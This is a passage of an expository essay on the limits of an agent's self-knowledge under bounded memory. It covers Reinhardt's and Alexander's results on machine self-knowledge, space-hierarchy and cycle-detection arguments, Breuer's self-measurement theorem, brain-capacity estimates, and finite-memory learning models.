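An agent can have an exact name for its state and still know very little about it. For example, a four-bit memory can hold a number from 0 to 15. At each step, the machine multiplies the number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, it goes to 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5, so "the state after eleven steps" is an exact name for 5, or 0101 in binary. It is easy to tell from this name that the number is odd, because the machine starts at an even number and switches between even and odd at each step. But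 to tell whether the number is greater than 7, one has to work through the steps or find another shortcut.

This machine visits all sixteen states before it returns to 0, so the count can take up to four bits. The machine already uses all four of its bits to store the number, so it has no room for the count.

For many programs, the quickest known way to find the result of a long run is to carry it out. A step-by-step simulation of a 400-bit memory generally needs another 400 bits, and the agent's own state changes while the simulation runs. But the commenter who proposed the simulation noticed that an agent that decides to erase its memory can predict, with almost no work, that its memory will be a row of zeros.

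Input makes the name longer, because the name must also record the input. Another commenter asked whether the simulation would also need a full record of the environment's states, and the proposer replied that he was assuming no input. But the bookkeeper reads figures all day. If she takes in one unpredictable bit at each step, she needs a million bits to record a million steps, far more than the 400 bits of the state she is trying to name.

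The name "what my rules yield after t steps" also assumes that the agent has followed its program without error, which the bookkeeper doubts. If she dropped a digit, she broke the rules of addition, and the name refers to the state she should have been in. A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's survey made a similar point about their embedded agent, Emmy, asking how she could know her source code perfectly or even be certain that she was a computing device. The reader thought such certainty would be dogmatic.

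### What Gödel's method forbids

Gödel's sentence about its own unprovability refers to itself in much the same way that a self-printing program reproduces itself. In 1986, William Reinhardt used such a sentence to show that a machine with a correct description of itself must lack another kind of self-knowledge. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) gives a short version of the proof.

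Here a machine is a program that prints a list of sentences, possibly forever, and it "knows" a sentence if the sentence is on its list. The sentences are about arithmetic and about what the machine knows. The list must include the tautologies and the standard axioms of arithmetic, and if it includes both "if P then Q" and P, it must also include Q. Every sentence on the list must be true, which rules out a machine that prints every sentence, since its list would include "0 is not equal to 0".

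The result concerns two further kinds of knowledge.

- A machine *knows its own code* if there is a number e such that, for every sentence S, it knows "I know S if and only if S is on the list that program number e prints".
- A machine *knows that it is truthful* if, for every sentence S, it knows "if I know S, then S".

Reinhardt's result is that no machine of this sort can know both. The proof runs as follows.

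1. Gödel's method provides a sentence G that arithmetic proves equivalent to "G is not on the list that program e prints".
2. Since the machine knows that it is program e, it can infer "I know G if and only if G is false".
3. Suppose that G is false. Then the machine knows G, and what it knows is true, so G is true after all. Hence G is true.
4. The machine knows every premise of this reasoning, so it knows G as well, and G is on its list.
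5. But G is true only if it is not on the list, which is a contradiction.

Step 4 works only if the machine is truthful and also *knows* the premise "if I know G, then G".

The contradiction disappears if the machine lacks one of the two kinds of knowledge. According to Alexander, Reinhardt conjectured and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. Alexander proved that a truthful machine can know exactly which code it has, as long as it doesn't know that it is truthful.

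| What the machine knows about itself | Possible? | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| its exact code, and that it is truthful | no | Reinhardt |
| that it has some code, and that it is truthful | yes | Carlson |
| its exact code, but not that it is truthful | yes | Alexander |

For each number e, Alexander writes down a theory that includes arithmetic and the claim that the machine knows exactly the sentences that program e prints. Some program prints everything that follows from this theory, and a mechanical rule gives that program's number from e. Kleene's theorem then guarantees that, for some e, program e prints exactly what follows from the theory about program e, so it is a machine with a correct account of its own code.

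So Gödel's method allows a complete self-description, but not together with a general guarantee of one's own truthfulness. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the memory. This restriction would hardly affect the bookkeeper, since she began by doubting that everything she believed was true. It may not apply to her supervisor either. Alexander also describes ranked families of machines in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine and knows that those ranked below it are truthful. A machine can therefore know both the code and the truthfulness of one ranked below it, although the lower machine can't know both about itself.

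### If the agent and its universe are finite

Reinhardt's machines have infinitely many sentences on their lists, more than any brain could store. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* builds a complete and consistent theory from finite sets alone. A universe with a limited capacity for information has a limited number of states. If agents' histories are also limited in length, there are only finitely many possible environments, histories and agent programs. A general statement about them is then shorthand for a finite list of particular ones. For a two-bit memory, "in every state, she is tired or has carried the digit" means the same as four statements joined by "and". Once every general statement is expanded this way, only "and", "or" and "not" connect the particular facts, so a computer can settle each statement by checking cases.

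Even if Hibbard is right, the full expansion of a general statement about a 400-bit memory would not fit in the universe. Hibbard suggests that inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems for agents.

Gödel's construction also limits what an agent with bounded memory can prove. A sound system of arithmetic, one that proves only truths, can express the sentence "this sentence has no proof of a million symbols or fewer". If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and a sound system can't prove a falsehood. So it has no such proof, which makes it true. It does have a longer proof, which checks that no string of up to a million symbols proves it. An agent with room for only a million symbols can't write down any proof of the sentence in the system, but an agent with enough memory could. The smaller agent may still accept the sentence by the reasoning above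 if it assumes that the system is sound.

Nor does a finite universe remove the proposition that the bookkeeper believes in no state. That diagonal argument needed only four states.

Hibbard's own agents work without a complete description of themselves. He points out that an agent can't use its present resources to work out what it would compute with greater ones. Instead, his agent records the values of its past actions, which it computes from their outcomes, and learns a model of that record together with its observations. As an example, he cites a study of chess programs, which found that the relationship between a program's search depth and its rating is approximate but regular enough to predict how well an improved version will play before anyone builds it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) again argues for using only finite sets and proposes self-modelling as a way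 for agents to judge the value of more computing power.

### If the agent makes mistakes

People also fall outside Reinhardt's theorem because they make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was widely accepted until Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890. Charlesworth (2014) uses this example in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* to explain why theorems about infallible reasoners may not apply to real ones, and his own theorem allows for error.

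The theorem concerns an agent A and a piece of software S that answers halting questions, perhaps badly. For every program P, A must be able to prove whether S gives a wrong answer about P. If S gives an answer, A must also be able to prove what it is, provided that the formal system allows such a proof. Finally, A must be able to prove that whatever S prints is at least an attempt at an answer. If A can do all this, then A can also prove that there is a halting question that A settles correctly and S does not.

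As in Turing's proof, the question is about a program that uses S to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. If S never answers, the program waits forever. S therefore never predicts this program correctly, but A can find the correct answer from what it can prove about S.

Turing's imagined decider has to be reliable, but Charlesworth does not assume that even 1% of S's answers are correct. A can be wrong about infinitely many things, as long as it is right about S.

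Suppose that S is an exact simulation of A. If A could prove all the required facts about S, then by the theorem it could prove that it correctly settles a question that its own simulation does not, which is impossible. So A cannot prove all the required facts about a program that simulates it. To draw a conclusion about self-understanding, Charlesworth adds the computer scientist Donald Knuth's thesis that fully understanding something requires being able to make deductions about a program that simulates it accurately. If that is right, no agent, human or artificial, can fully understand itself in this deductive sense, even if it can make mistakes.

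Knuth's thesis sets a higher standard than the usual one, by which people understand a clock if they can explain how it works and repair it. The theorem also allows an agent to hold its own text, since it limits only what the agent can prove about its own answers. And it adds little about a bookkeeper with limited memory. To meet the theorem's condition, she would have to supply a proof about each of infinitely many programs. If she has to hold each proof in her memory, she has room for only finitely many different ones, so she fails for lack of space, regardless of self-reference.

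## The reply from spare capacity

The reply from spare capacity is that the bookkeeper can describe part of her memory, even though she cannot describe every state of her whole memory inside that memory. She does her sums with one part and uses the memory left over to describe that part.

### What a divided memory can hold

Suppose the working part has k bits and the spare part has m bits. To specify any state the working part might be in, the spare part needs a different setting for each of the 2^k possible states, so m must be at least k. Copying the working part bit for bit takes exactly k bits, so one half of a memory can completely describe the other half. An agent with 400 bits in all can hold a full description of 200 of them.

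Propositions take far more room. The spare memory can hold any given proposition about the working part only if m is at least 2^k, and storing a separate seven-bit probability for every state takes 7 × 2^k bits. The table gives the largest working part, in bits, that a given amount of spare memory can cover.

| Spare bits | Any one state | Any one proposition | A probability for every state |
|---|---|---|---|
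| 100 | 100 | 6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 19 | 17 |
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 49 | 47 |

Doubling the spare memory adds only one bit to the figure for propositions.

The column for single states supports much of the defender's reply. An agent can hold a complete and exact description of a large part of itself, and nothing in Gödel or Turing rules this out. The column for propositions also helps if the bookkeeper has few doubts. If nine yes-or-no facts about her brain cover everything that could have spoiled her total, a thousand spare bits can hold any proposition about them. But the objection was to an ideal reasoner, who must be able to hold any proposition, and 10^15 spare bits let her do this for only 49 bits. She also has no description of the spare part, which has 2^m possible states.

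The copy can also describe itself if the spare half always matches the working half and the agent reads it by the rule "this, twice". But then the spare half can contain nothing except the copy. As soon as she uses some of it to reason about what she has copied, the halves stop matching and the description is wrong.

### Predicting the working part

If she can see the state of the working part, she can also work out what it will do next, provided that she knows its rules and nothing enters it from outside. A watcher can find out whether a deterministic k-bit machine ever stops by following it for 2^k steps, just as eight steps were enough for three bits. But a watcher who only counts steps has to follow all 2^k of them even if the machine fell into a short loop at the start.

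Donald Knuth published a better method in 1969 and credited it to Robert Floyd. The watcher runs two simulated copies of the machine, and in each round she moves one copy forward one step and the other two. If the fast copy stops, the machine stops. If the two copies are ever in the same state after the start, the machine has reached that state at two different times, so it is looping. If the machine loops, the copies must eventually meet, because once both are in the loop, the fast copy gains one step on the slow one each round and cannot skip past it.

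Take a four-bit machine that holds a number from 0 to 15. It stops if it reaches 15. Otherwise it squares the number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 2, 5, 10, then back to 5, and so on.

| Round | Slow copy | Fast copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

The copies meet in round 4, so the machine never stops. The watcher used four bits for each copy, plus room for the rules and a little working space. Watching a k-bit machine takes about 2k bits, so an agent with a little over 3k bits can find out whether k of them will ever stop changing. This may still take a very long time, because Floyd's method saves little time if the machine runs through most of its states before repeating one.

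A more difficult condition is that the machine must have no input. The bookkeeper reads figures, so she would have to predict those too. Her working part may also receive signals from the spare part, and if one of them is the prediction, it may change what the working part does. Within these limits, though, the halting problem does not prevent an agent from predicting part of itself.

### Turing's argument with memory counted

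The objector wanted a diagonal argument about storage. Neither Gödel nor Turing supplied one, but Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis did in 1965. Their *space hierarchy theorem* implies that programs with more memory can solve problems that no program with much less memory can solve.

The theorem concerns how memory grows with the length of the input. Let s(n) be the number of bits a program may use on an input of length n, and suppose a program can compute s(n) using no more than s(n) bits. Then some yes-or-no problem can be solved with memory proportional to s(n), but not by any program whose memory becomes a negligible fraction of s(n) as inputs get longer. For instance, some problem can be solved with memory proportional to n² but not with memory proportional to n.

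The proof builds a contrary program D, much as Turing did.

1. D receives the text of a program P, of length n, and marks off s(n) bits of memory.
2. Inside those bits, it simulates what P does when P receives its own text.
3. If P answers yes, D answers no. In every other case, including a simulation that loops or runs out of room, D answers yes.
4. If P needs much less memory than s(n), the simulation fits, so D and P give different answers about this text. (If the text is too short for the simulation to fit, one can pad it with blank lines.) Hence P does not solve the problem that D solves.

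Unlike the program in Turing's proof, D can receive its own text as input without contradiction. The simulated D needs all the memory the real D has set aside, plus some overhead, so the simulation overflows and D outputs yes.

Step 3 requires D to detect when P is looping. D can count P's steps, as the patient watcher did, or use a method from Michael Sipser's *Halting Space-Bounded Computations* (1980). Sipser showed that for any deterministic program with a memory limit, there is another that keeps to the same limit, outputs "yes" in the same cases and always halts. His method works even if the program has no way to calculate the limit. Each state of a deterministic machine has only one successor, so the states that lead to "yes" form a tree with "yes" at its root. The new program searches this tree backwards from "yes", and if the search ends without finding the starting state, the old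 program never outputs "yes". In the four-bit example, the state before 15 would have to be a number whose square leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 16. Squares leave only 0, 1, 4 or 9, so no state leads to 15 and the search ends at once.

Each step of a Turing machine changes only one cell, so the search can retrace its path with little more memory than a single state takes. It doesn't need the second copy that Floyd's method requires.

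Sipser's result is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, even though his halting program uses no more memory than the original. Sipser gives each program its own replacement, with that program's rules built in. D is a single program that must handle every P, so it needs room for P's text and for translating P's memory into its own format. D can still use Sipser's backward search in step 2.

The hierarchy theorem partly supports the objector. If a program could predict the answers of every program with memory limit s(n), one could reverse its predictions and solve D's problem. So a general predictor needs more than a vanishing fraction of the memory limit of the programs it predicts. But this requirement is mild, since it is only proportional to the memory being predicted, and the defender had already offered to use about 2k bits to predict k. The theorem also contradicts the objector's remark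 that extra memory would not help, because it shows that extra memory lets programs solve more problems.

It also does not set a number of bits for any actual agent. It compares programs on inputs of every length, while an agent with 400 bits of memory faces a finite number of questions about machines of a given size. In principle, a designer could build a table of the right answers into the agent's rules.

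### Three ways to find more room

If the spare part is too small for a full copy, the bookkeeper might look at her working part one piece at a time, which is enough to answer many questions. For example, to count the 1s in a working part of 400 bits, she needs nine bits for the running total and nine for her place in the row. She ends up with a correct count, but no description of the working part's other details or of the eighteen bits she used for counting.

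The working part must also not change while she reads it. Suppose her two original bits are at 01, "rested, digit dropped", when she reads the first and gets 0. She then grows tired, which changes the bits to 11, and notices the dropped digit and carries it, which changes them to 10. Now she reads the second bit and gets 0. She has therefore recorded 00, "rested, digit carried", the most reassuring of the four states, although she was never in it.

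The agent may disturb her brain by inspecting it. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, points out that observers inside a system must interact with whatever they inspect, which alters both it and them. He adds that quantum mechanics makes this unavoidable, since an interaction exchanges at least one discrete quantum. When a computer reads a memory cell, the effect on the cell can be negligible, but the effect on the computer is not, because it has to store what it reads.

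She could avoid the problem of the moving target by stopping work, copying the working part into the spare part, and then resuming. The copy is a true record of a past moment, but it omits what the spare part held before the copy overwrote it and everything that has happened since.

A memory can sometimes preserve its whole past state. An odometer that reads 457 must have read 456 a kilometre ago. The same is true of any memory whose rules never lead from two different states to the same one, since each state then determines the one before it. But this uses every bit, so it leaves no room to learn anything. If one unpredictable bit arrives from outside, an n-bit memory has only 2^n states in which to record 2^(n+1) combinations of old state and new bit, so the agent has to forget as much as she takes in.

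Paper seems to be the best solution, because it is outside her brain. A 400-bit state fits on a postcard. If someone could read off her state and write it down, the postcard would describe all of her memory at that moment, including the part she would otherwise have needed to store the description.

But she can use the postcard only by reading it, and what she reads goes into her memory and changes it. She still can't hold the whole description in mind and have room left to think. For many purposes this hardly matters. People do long division on paper while keeping very little in their heads, and the bookkeeper could check a long proof about her own brain in the same way. The objector may answer that the paper has now become part of her memory. She would then have to describe the brain and the paper together, and no part of that larger system can describe all of its states. If the paper is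 not part of her memory, the record is complete but is not one of her beliefs.

### Breuer's theorem

The objector's point about the larger system generalizes to systems that are not made of bits. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The proof covers both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or by chance.

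The proof relies on two assumptions:

- The observer is a proper part of the system, so at least two states of the whole system include the same state of the observer.
- What the observer infers must be consistent with its own state. If being in state a indicates to the observer that the whole system is in state s, then s must be a state in which the observer is in a.

Suppose two states of the whole system, s and t, include the same observer state a. To tell them apart, the observer would have to be in one state when the system is in s and a different one when it is in t, but it is in a both times. For example, if the observer is the first two bits of a three-bit memory, it is in state 00 when the memory is in 000 and when it is in 001, and it interprets 00 the same way in both cases. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, explains the classical case in similar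 terms, saying that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

This adds little to the counting limit for a finite memory, but it matters more for infinite systems, where the counting limit doesn't apply. An observer made up of every second bit in an endless row has as many bits as the whole row, so it has room for a copy of the whole row. But if one of the other bits flips while the observer's bits stay the same, the copy is out of date and nothing in the observer shows it.

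The assumption about proper parts is close to the conclusion it supports, and it can fail. If the laws of nature tied the state of the rest of the system to the observer's state, as in the memory whose halves always match, the observer's state would determine the state of the whole system. It is hard to believe that the bookkeeper's world is like that, but ruling it out requires an assumption about physics as well as logic.

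The theorem also does not rule out that the observer is right about its actual state. An observer that reads 00 as 000 has a perfect description whenever the system is in 000. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, would not call this perfect observation. He requires the correct answer whatever state the observed system is in, because a device stuck on "yes" might be right half the time without observing anything. He uses a diagonal argument to prove that every observer has some yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly, and so cannot perfectly observe its own state. His result is a physical analogue of the proposition that the bookkeeper does not believe, whatever state it is in.

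Breuer's theorem is restricted to present states because its consistency assumption relies on the observer's state today being part of the system's state today. The observer's state today is not part of the system's state yesterday, so the proof does not cover a record of yesterday. In a finite deterministic system, the counting limit still applies to such a record, because today's observer has too few states to keep a different record for each state the whole system could have been in. Breuer later argued that an observer in a deterministic world must be partly ignorant of the past of any system that properly contains it.

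The quantum case is more disputed. Mayburov considers a two-state observer measuring a particle with two possible spins. If the particle starts in a superposition of both, the standard equation puts the particle and the observer into a joint superposition. According to Mayburov, Breuer concluded that the observer could tell this superposition from a definite outcome, and so would never experience the collapse to a single result that physicists report. Mayburov objects that the observer would need a measurable quantity of its own that differed between the two cases, and that quantum mechanics provides none. On his account, the observer therefore finds a single result at random. This dispute does not affect a memory whose bits are always definitely 0 or 1.

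States can also be indistinguishable for a reason unrelated to being part of a system. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a speculative framework that extends to quantum measurement and gravity, Fagan (2026) equates differences in information with differences between basins of attraction. A basin is a group of physical states that settle towards the same condition, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Two physical states in the same basin carry the same information, so an agent has far fewer informational states than physical ones. This grouping does not eliminate Breuer's pairs. Even if 000 and 001 lie in separate basins, the two-bit observer will still miss the difference, because the bit that changes lies outside it.

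### Numbers for a human brain

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply the human brain's roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, by about five bits for the strength of each. Recording all the strengths at one moment would therefore take about 5 × 10^14 bits. In principle, half of a memory that size could hold a copy of the other half.

The same paper estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit. The estimate ignores how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't affect the task. Other activities give similar figures. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfold take in about 12 bits per second while memorising it, and record holders in memory contests manage about 5 for binary digits and 18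 for packs of cards.

At 10 bits per second, writing out a snapshot of one's own synapses would take 5 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.6 million years.

| What she writes out | Bits | Time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One state of a 400-bit memory | 400 | 40 seconds |
| A genome and a century of experience | 3.8 × 10^10 | 120 years |
| Half of her synapses | 2.5 × 10^14 | 800,000 years |
| All of her synapses | 5 × 10^14 | 1.6 million years |

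At the rates from the memory contests, she would need about 0.9 to 3.2 million years to cover all her synapses. They would have changed long before she finished.

The limit of 10 bits per second applies to perception and action, and data moves much faster inside the brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. If all of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons did so at once, they would take about eight minutes to transmit as much data as the snapshot contains. But the neurons would also have to read the strengths of their synapses and send them to a store elsewhere, and these figures give no reason to think that they can.

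Energy is not the obstacle either. Fagan's framework generalises Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. At body temperature, erasing 5 × 10^14 bits releases a minimum of about 1.5 millionths of a joule, and a brain uses around 20 joules every second.

Zheng and Meister call the figure of 5 × 10^14 bits a vast overestimate, because it treats every combination of synaptic strengths as a workable brain. They get a tighter estimate by adding up the information that could have shaped the brain. The genome contributes at most 6 × 10^9 bits, and a hundred years of taking in 10 bits per second, without sleep, contributes about 3 × 10^10 more. The total is less than five gigabytes, some ten thousand times less than the synapses could hold. They conclude that the brain has plenty of room for inefficient or repetitive storage.

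A defender can't assume that this gap is spare capacity. Memory that holds the same thing many times over is not blank, and a brain may need the repetition because its parts are unreliable. The smaller estimate also understates the length of a snapshot. It counts what the genes and senses put in, but leaves out the accidents of growth and chemistry that make one synapse a little stronger than the next, which a description of the actual strengths would have to include.

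Even the larger estimate could be too small for a complete description. The synapse count and the number of bits per synapse are both rough, and the calculation covers only synaptic strengths. If any of 10^11 neurons could connect to any other, specifying where each synapse leads would take up to 37 more bits per synapse, and the total would rise about eightfold. Real wiring is far more regular, so describing it would take fewer extra bits, but nobody knows how many fewer.

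This uncertainty makes little difference for propositions. A spare memory of 10^15 bits, twice the size of the whole snapshot, could hold any proposition about up to 49 of the snapshot's bits, but the strengths of ten synapses take 50.

The snapshot also omits which neurons are firing. When the bookkeeper carries a digit in her head for a few seconds, it may exist mainly as a pattern of firing. In that case, a full list of her synapses, which would take her 1.6 million years to write out, might not show whether she had dropped the digit.

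## The reply that most brain states do not matter

The other reply is that the bookkeeper can reason about classes of brain states instead of single states, which leaves her less to describe. The states within a class differ only in ways that don't affect whether she should trust her total.

### Two classes in place of a trillion states

Suppose she has 40 bits of memory and so 2^40 possible states, about 1.1 trillion. As before, the probability that she is tired is 0.2. She gets 20% of her totals wrong when she is tired and 2% when she is rested. (She drops digits more often than that, but catches some of them in time.) Her chance of error is

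0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.040 + 0.016 = 0.056,

or 5.6%. The calculation needs three probabilities, which take 21 bits at seven bits each.

It is also enough for her to decide whether to check a total. If checking takes one minute and an uncaught error loses her thirty, skipping the check loses her 0.056 × 30 = 1.68 minutes on average, so she should check. If she learned that she was rested, the average loss would fall to 0.6 minutes and she could skip the check.

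| Task | Bits for 2^40 states | Bits for 2 classes | Bits for c classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one | 40 | 1 | log2 c, rounded up |
| Hold an arbitrary proposition | 1.1 trillion | 2 | c |
| Hold a probability for each | 7.7 trillion | 14 | 7c |

The last two columns would be the same whether she had 400 bits of memory or a billion. An arbitrary proposition still takes one bit for each item it might include, but the items are now classes of states. Her 1,000 spare bits could hold any proposition about the states of only nine bits of her memory, but they can hold any proposition about 1,000 classes, however many states each class contains.

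Grouping also avoids the problem she had when she listed half her states and gave the rest zero probability, because every state belongs to some class.

### When the grouping is safe

For a single decision, she needs only the average error rate in each class. This is true even if her brain is deterministic, so that each of the trillion states leads to either a right or a wrong total. If 20% of the totals she reaches when tired are wrong and she can't tell which, 20% is still the right probability of error for her to use.

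But if she wants to ignore the differences within a class no matter what she learns later, the class has to meet a stricter condition. All its states must have the same bearing on the decision, which here means the same chance of error. If the future matters too, they must also have the same probability of moving to each class at the next step. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell call this second requirement lumpability in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. If a chain is lumpable, its classes form a smaller Markov chain, and she can predict the next class from the current one without knowing the exact state.

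The bookkeeper's two classes may fail this test. Suppose that half of her tired states come from hunger and half from lack of sleep. She makes errors 20% of the time in both, so the cause of her tiredness doesn't affect today's total. But a tea break restores her with probability 0.9 if she is hungry and only 0.1 if she is short of sleep. With only two classes, she can use only the average probability, 0.5. If she stays rested once a break restores her, her chance of error after each break is as follows.

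| Breaks taken | With two classes | With hunger and lack of sleep kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.3% |

The first break relieves most of the tiredness caused by hunger, so nine tenths of the remaining tired cases come from lack of sleep, and further breaks do little for them. The two-class calculation still treats hunger and lack of sleep as equally common causes, so it overestimates how much further breaks will help. Using three classes (rested, hungry, short of sleep) corrects this, and she can specify any one of them in two bits.

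Evidence can spoil a grouping in the same way. If she yawns more when she is short of sleep than when she is hungry, a yawn is a reason to expect less from the next break, but she cannot record this if she groups both states as "tired".

A more serious limit appears when she has many questions. Any yes-or-no question about her state sorts the states into two classes, but different questions sort them differently. She cannot use "tired" and "rested" to find out whether the number of 1s in her memory is even. To keep track of the answers to k unrelated questions, she may need 2^k classes. If she asks one question about each of her forty bits, she is back to 2^40 classes. The reply therefore works well for a bookkeeper with a few questions, but not for an ideal reasoner. A question about what she will answer raises a further problem, because answering it can move her to another class.

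### Learning with a few memory states

An agent can group its evidence as well as its states. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally probable. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 sequences, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent can therefore group the sequences by the lead of heads over tails without losing any information about the coin's bias. After ten tosses, the lead has only eleven possible values. But it can grow without limit as the tosses continue, so an agent with a fixed number of memory states must eventually merge some leads that imply different odds.

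*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) gives the exact loss from merging them for an agent that has m memory states and has to decide between two hypotheses. A fixed rule, which may involve chance, determines the agent's next state from its present state and the latest observation. Another fixed rule assigns a guess to each state. The agent keeps no other record, so its present state holds everything it has learned.

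Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz give the result in a simple form for hypotheses that start out equally probable, in their survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023). The lowest possible error rate in the long run is

1 / (1 + γ^((m − 1)/2)),

where γ measures how informative one observation can be. To find γ, take the most that an observation can multiply the odds by and divide it by the least. For the coin this is 1.5 divided by 2/3, or 2.25, and the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 1.5^(m − 1)).

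| Memory | States | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 40% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 22.9% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 5.5% |
| 4 bits | 16 | 0.23% |

An agent with four bits of memory does very well. If it instead used its sixteen states to record both the number of tosses and the number of heads, it would run out of states after four tosses, when its best guess would still be wrong 35% of the time. Berg and colleagues note that the number of states needed for such a tally is proportional to the square of the number of tosses.

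Hellman and Cover's agent gets close to the limit by arranging its states in a row. Heads moves it one state up and tails moves it one state down. At the top it almost always ignores tails, and at the bottom it almost always ignores heads. With three states, the long-run error depends on how often a contrary toss makes the agent leave an end state.

| Contrary tosses that move it from an end | Long-run error |
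|---|---|
| All | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 30.9% |
| None | 40% |

An agent in the middle state has no idea which coin it has, so it should spend little time there. But if it never left the end states, the first toss would fix its opinion permanently. It can avoid both problems by leaving the end states only rarely. By leaving them more rarely, it can get as close as it likes to the three-state limit of 30.8%, but it then takes longer to settle down.

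The rule must be randomised to make these rare departures. Berg and colleagues report that Hellman and Cover also showed that, for any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic rule does little better than guessing while a randomised one is almost always right.

### The belief that goes with a state

Economists have asked what such an agent ought to believe, given the state it finds itself in. The agent in Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, receives a series of signals, each of which points to the truth with the same probability. After each signal there is a small fixed chance that the series ends and the agent has to choose. Wilson attaches a probability to every memory state by working out how often the agent would end up there under each hypothesis. As the chance of stopping becomes very small, the beliefs for the coin with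 five memory states approach these values:

| Memory state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 60% coin | 16.5% | 30.8% | 50% | 69.2% | 83.5% |

In state 4, the agent has the belief a Bayesian would have after seeing three heads and one tail, though it may have seen thousands of tosses. This belief is still correct for an agent that knows the rule and knows only that it is in state 4. To hold it, the agent does not need a description of the other states it might have been in, or of the many histories that could have led to this one.

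With so few states, the agent does worse in the short run. It rarely leaves an end state, so a few early signals can make it ignore later ones. Wilson gives the example of two agents with four memory states each, one starting in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive a low signal and then two high ones. The first drops to state 1 and probably stays there, while the second drops to state 2 and then rises to state 4. The same evidence has made each agent more confident of what it already favoured.

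Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment in which students who supported or opposed capital punishment read the same studies and moved further apart in their views. The model shows that such behaviour can result from the best available use of a small memory, but not that this is why the students behaved as they did. Over a long series of signals, the bias reverses and the most recent signals get too much weight.

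In these models the number of states is fixed in advance. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2022) limits how much information memory can carry from one period to the next, and lets the agent choose what to carry. The agent must forecast a quantity that varies around an unknown average. It could keep a blurred record of every past observation, or an exact record of the last few. Among the kinds of memory the paper considers, the best is a single number, a blurred copy of the agent's current estimate of the average. So in this case the agent's choice of what to ignore is a result of the calculation rather than an assumption.

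Because the copy is blurred, the estimate never settles. Suppose memory can carry half a bit per period, and the unknown average is initially as uncertain as a single observation is noisy. Their equations then imply weights of about 41% for the newest observation, 12% for the one before and under 4% for the one before that, however long the series has run. With perfect memory, the hundredth observation would have a weight of about 1%.

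### Who does the calculation?

An objector might say that these agents only seem to manage with little memory because a designer does the calculations for them. The designer chooses the rule, calculates which guess goes with which state, and knows that 69.2% is the right belief for state 4, while the agent just moves up and down a row of states.

Part of this complaint concerns what counts as memory. The figures above cover the agent's states but not the rule for updating them, as Berg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Written out in full, a deterministic rule for eight states and two signals has sixteen entries of three bits each. That is 48 bits, while the agent's memory is only three bits. The rule "up on heads, down on tails" is much shorter, but it still has to be stored somewhere.

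A clock can also serve as hidden memory. If the rule can depend on the number of tosses so far, three states are enough to make the error as small as one likes, because a clock outside the agent keeps the count. Berg and colleagues exclude such rules for this reason. Around 1970, Chandrasekaran complained that almost all existing procedures had either worse performance or "hidden memory". The forecaster of Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues also gets some help from a clock, since it can use the number of periods that have passed without storing it in memory.

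The rest of the complaint concerns who chooses the rule. A three-bit agent has eight memory states, and with two possible signals there are 8^16, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules for moving between them, which is more than the agent can search. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) models an agent with finitely many memory states that is free to optimise its rule for using them. Whether bounded rationality can be modelled as a rational choice among rules at all is a question raised in a footnote to the paper. The question is awkward because finding the best rule may require a larger mind than the agent has.

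This matters less for the bookkeeper than it seems to. Her confidence can match her reliability without any calculation if she was trained well or developed good habits by trial and error. That would be good judgement but hardly ideal reasoning. To reason about her confidence as well, she needs the number of her present state and a short formula. In Wilson's model with N states, the odds attached to state i are 1.5^(2i − N − 1), which for state 4 of 5 is 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. Anyone who can do this calculation can explain why she believes what she does.

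Wilson also proved that the designer and the agent would agree. If the rule is the best one overall, an agent that pauses in any state and works out its beliefs will never expect to do better by moving to a different state just this once, taking its behaviour on all other occasions as given. Wilson (2014) treats the problem as a game in which a new player runs each memory state in each period. The agreement depends on the constant chance that the process ends, which makes every period look alike. In other problems, an agent that pauses to think may want to abandon a rule that was the best one available when the agent adopted it.

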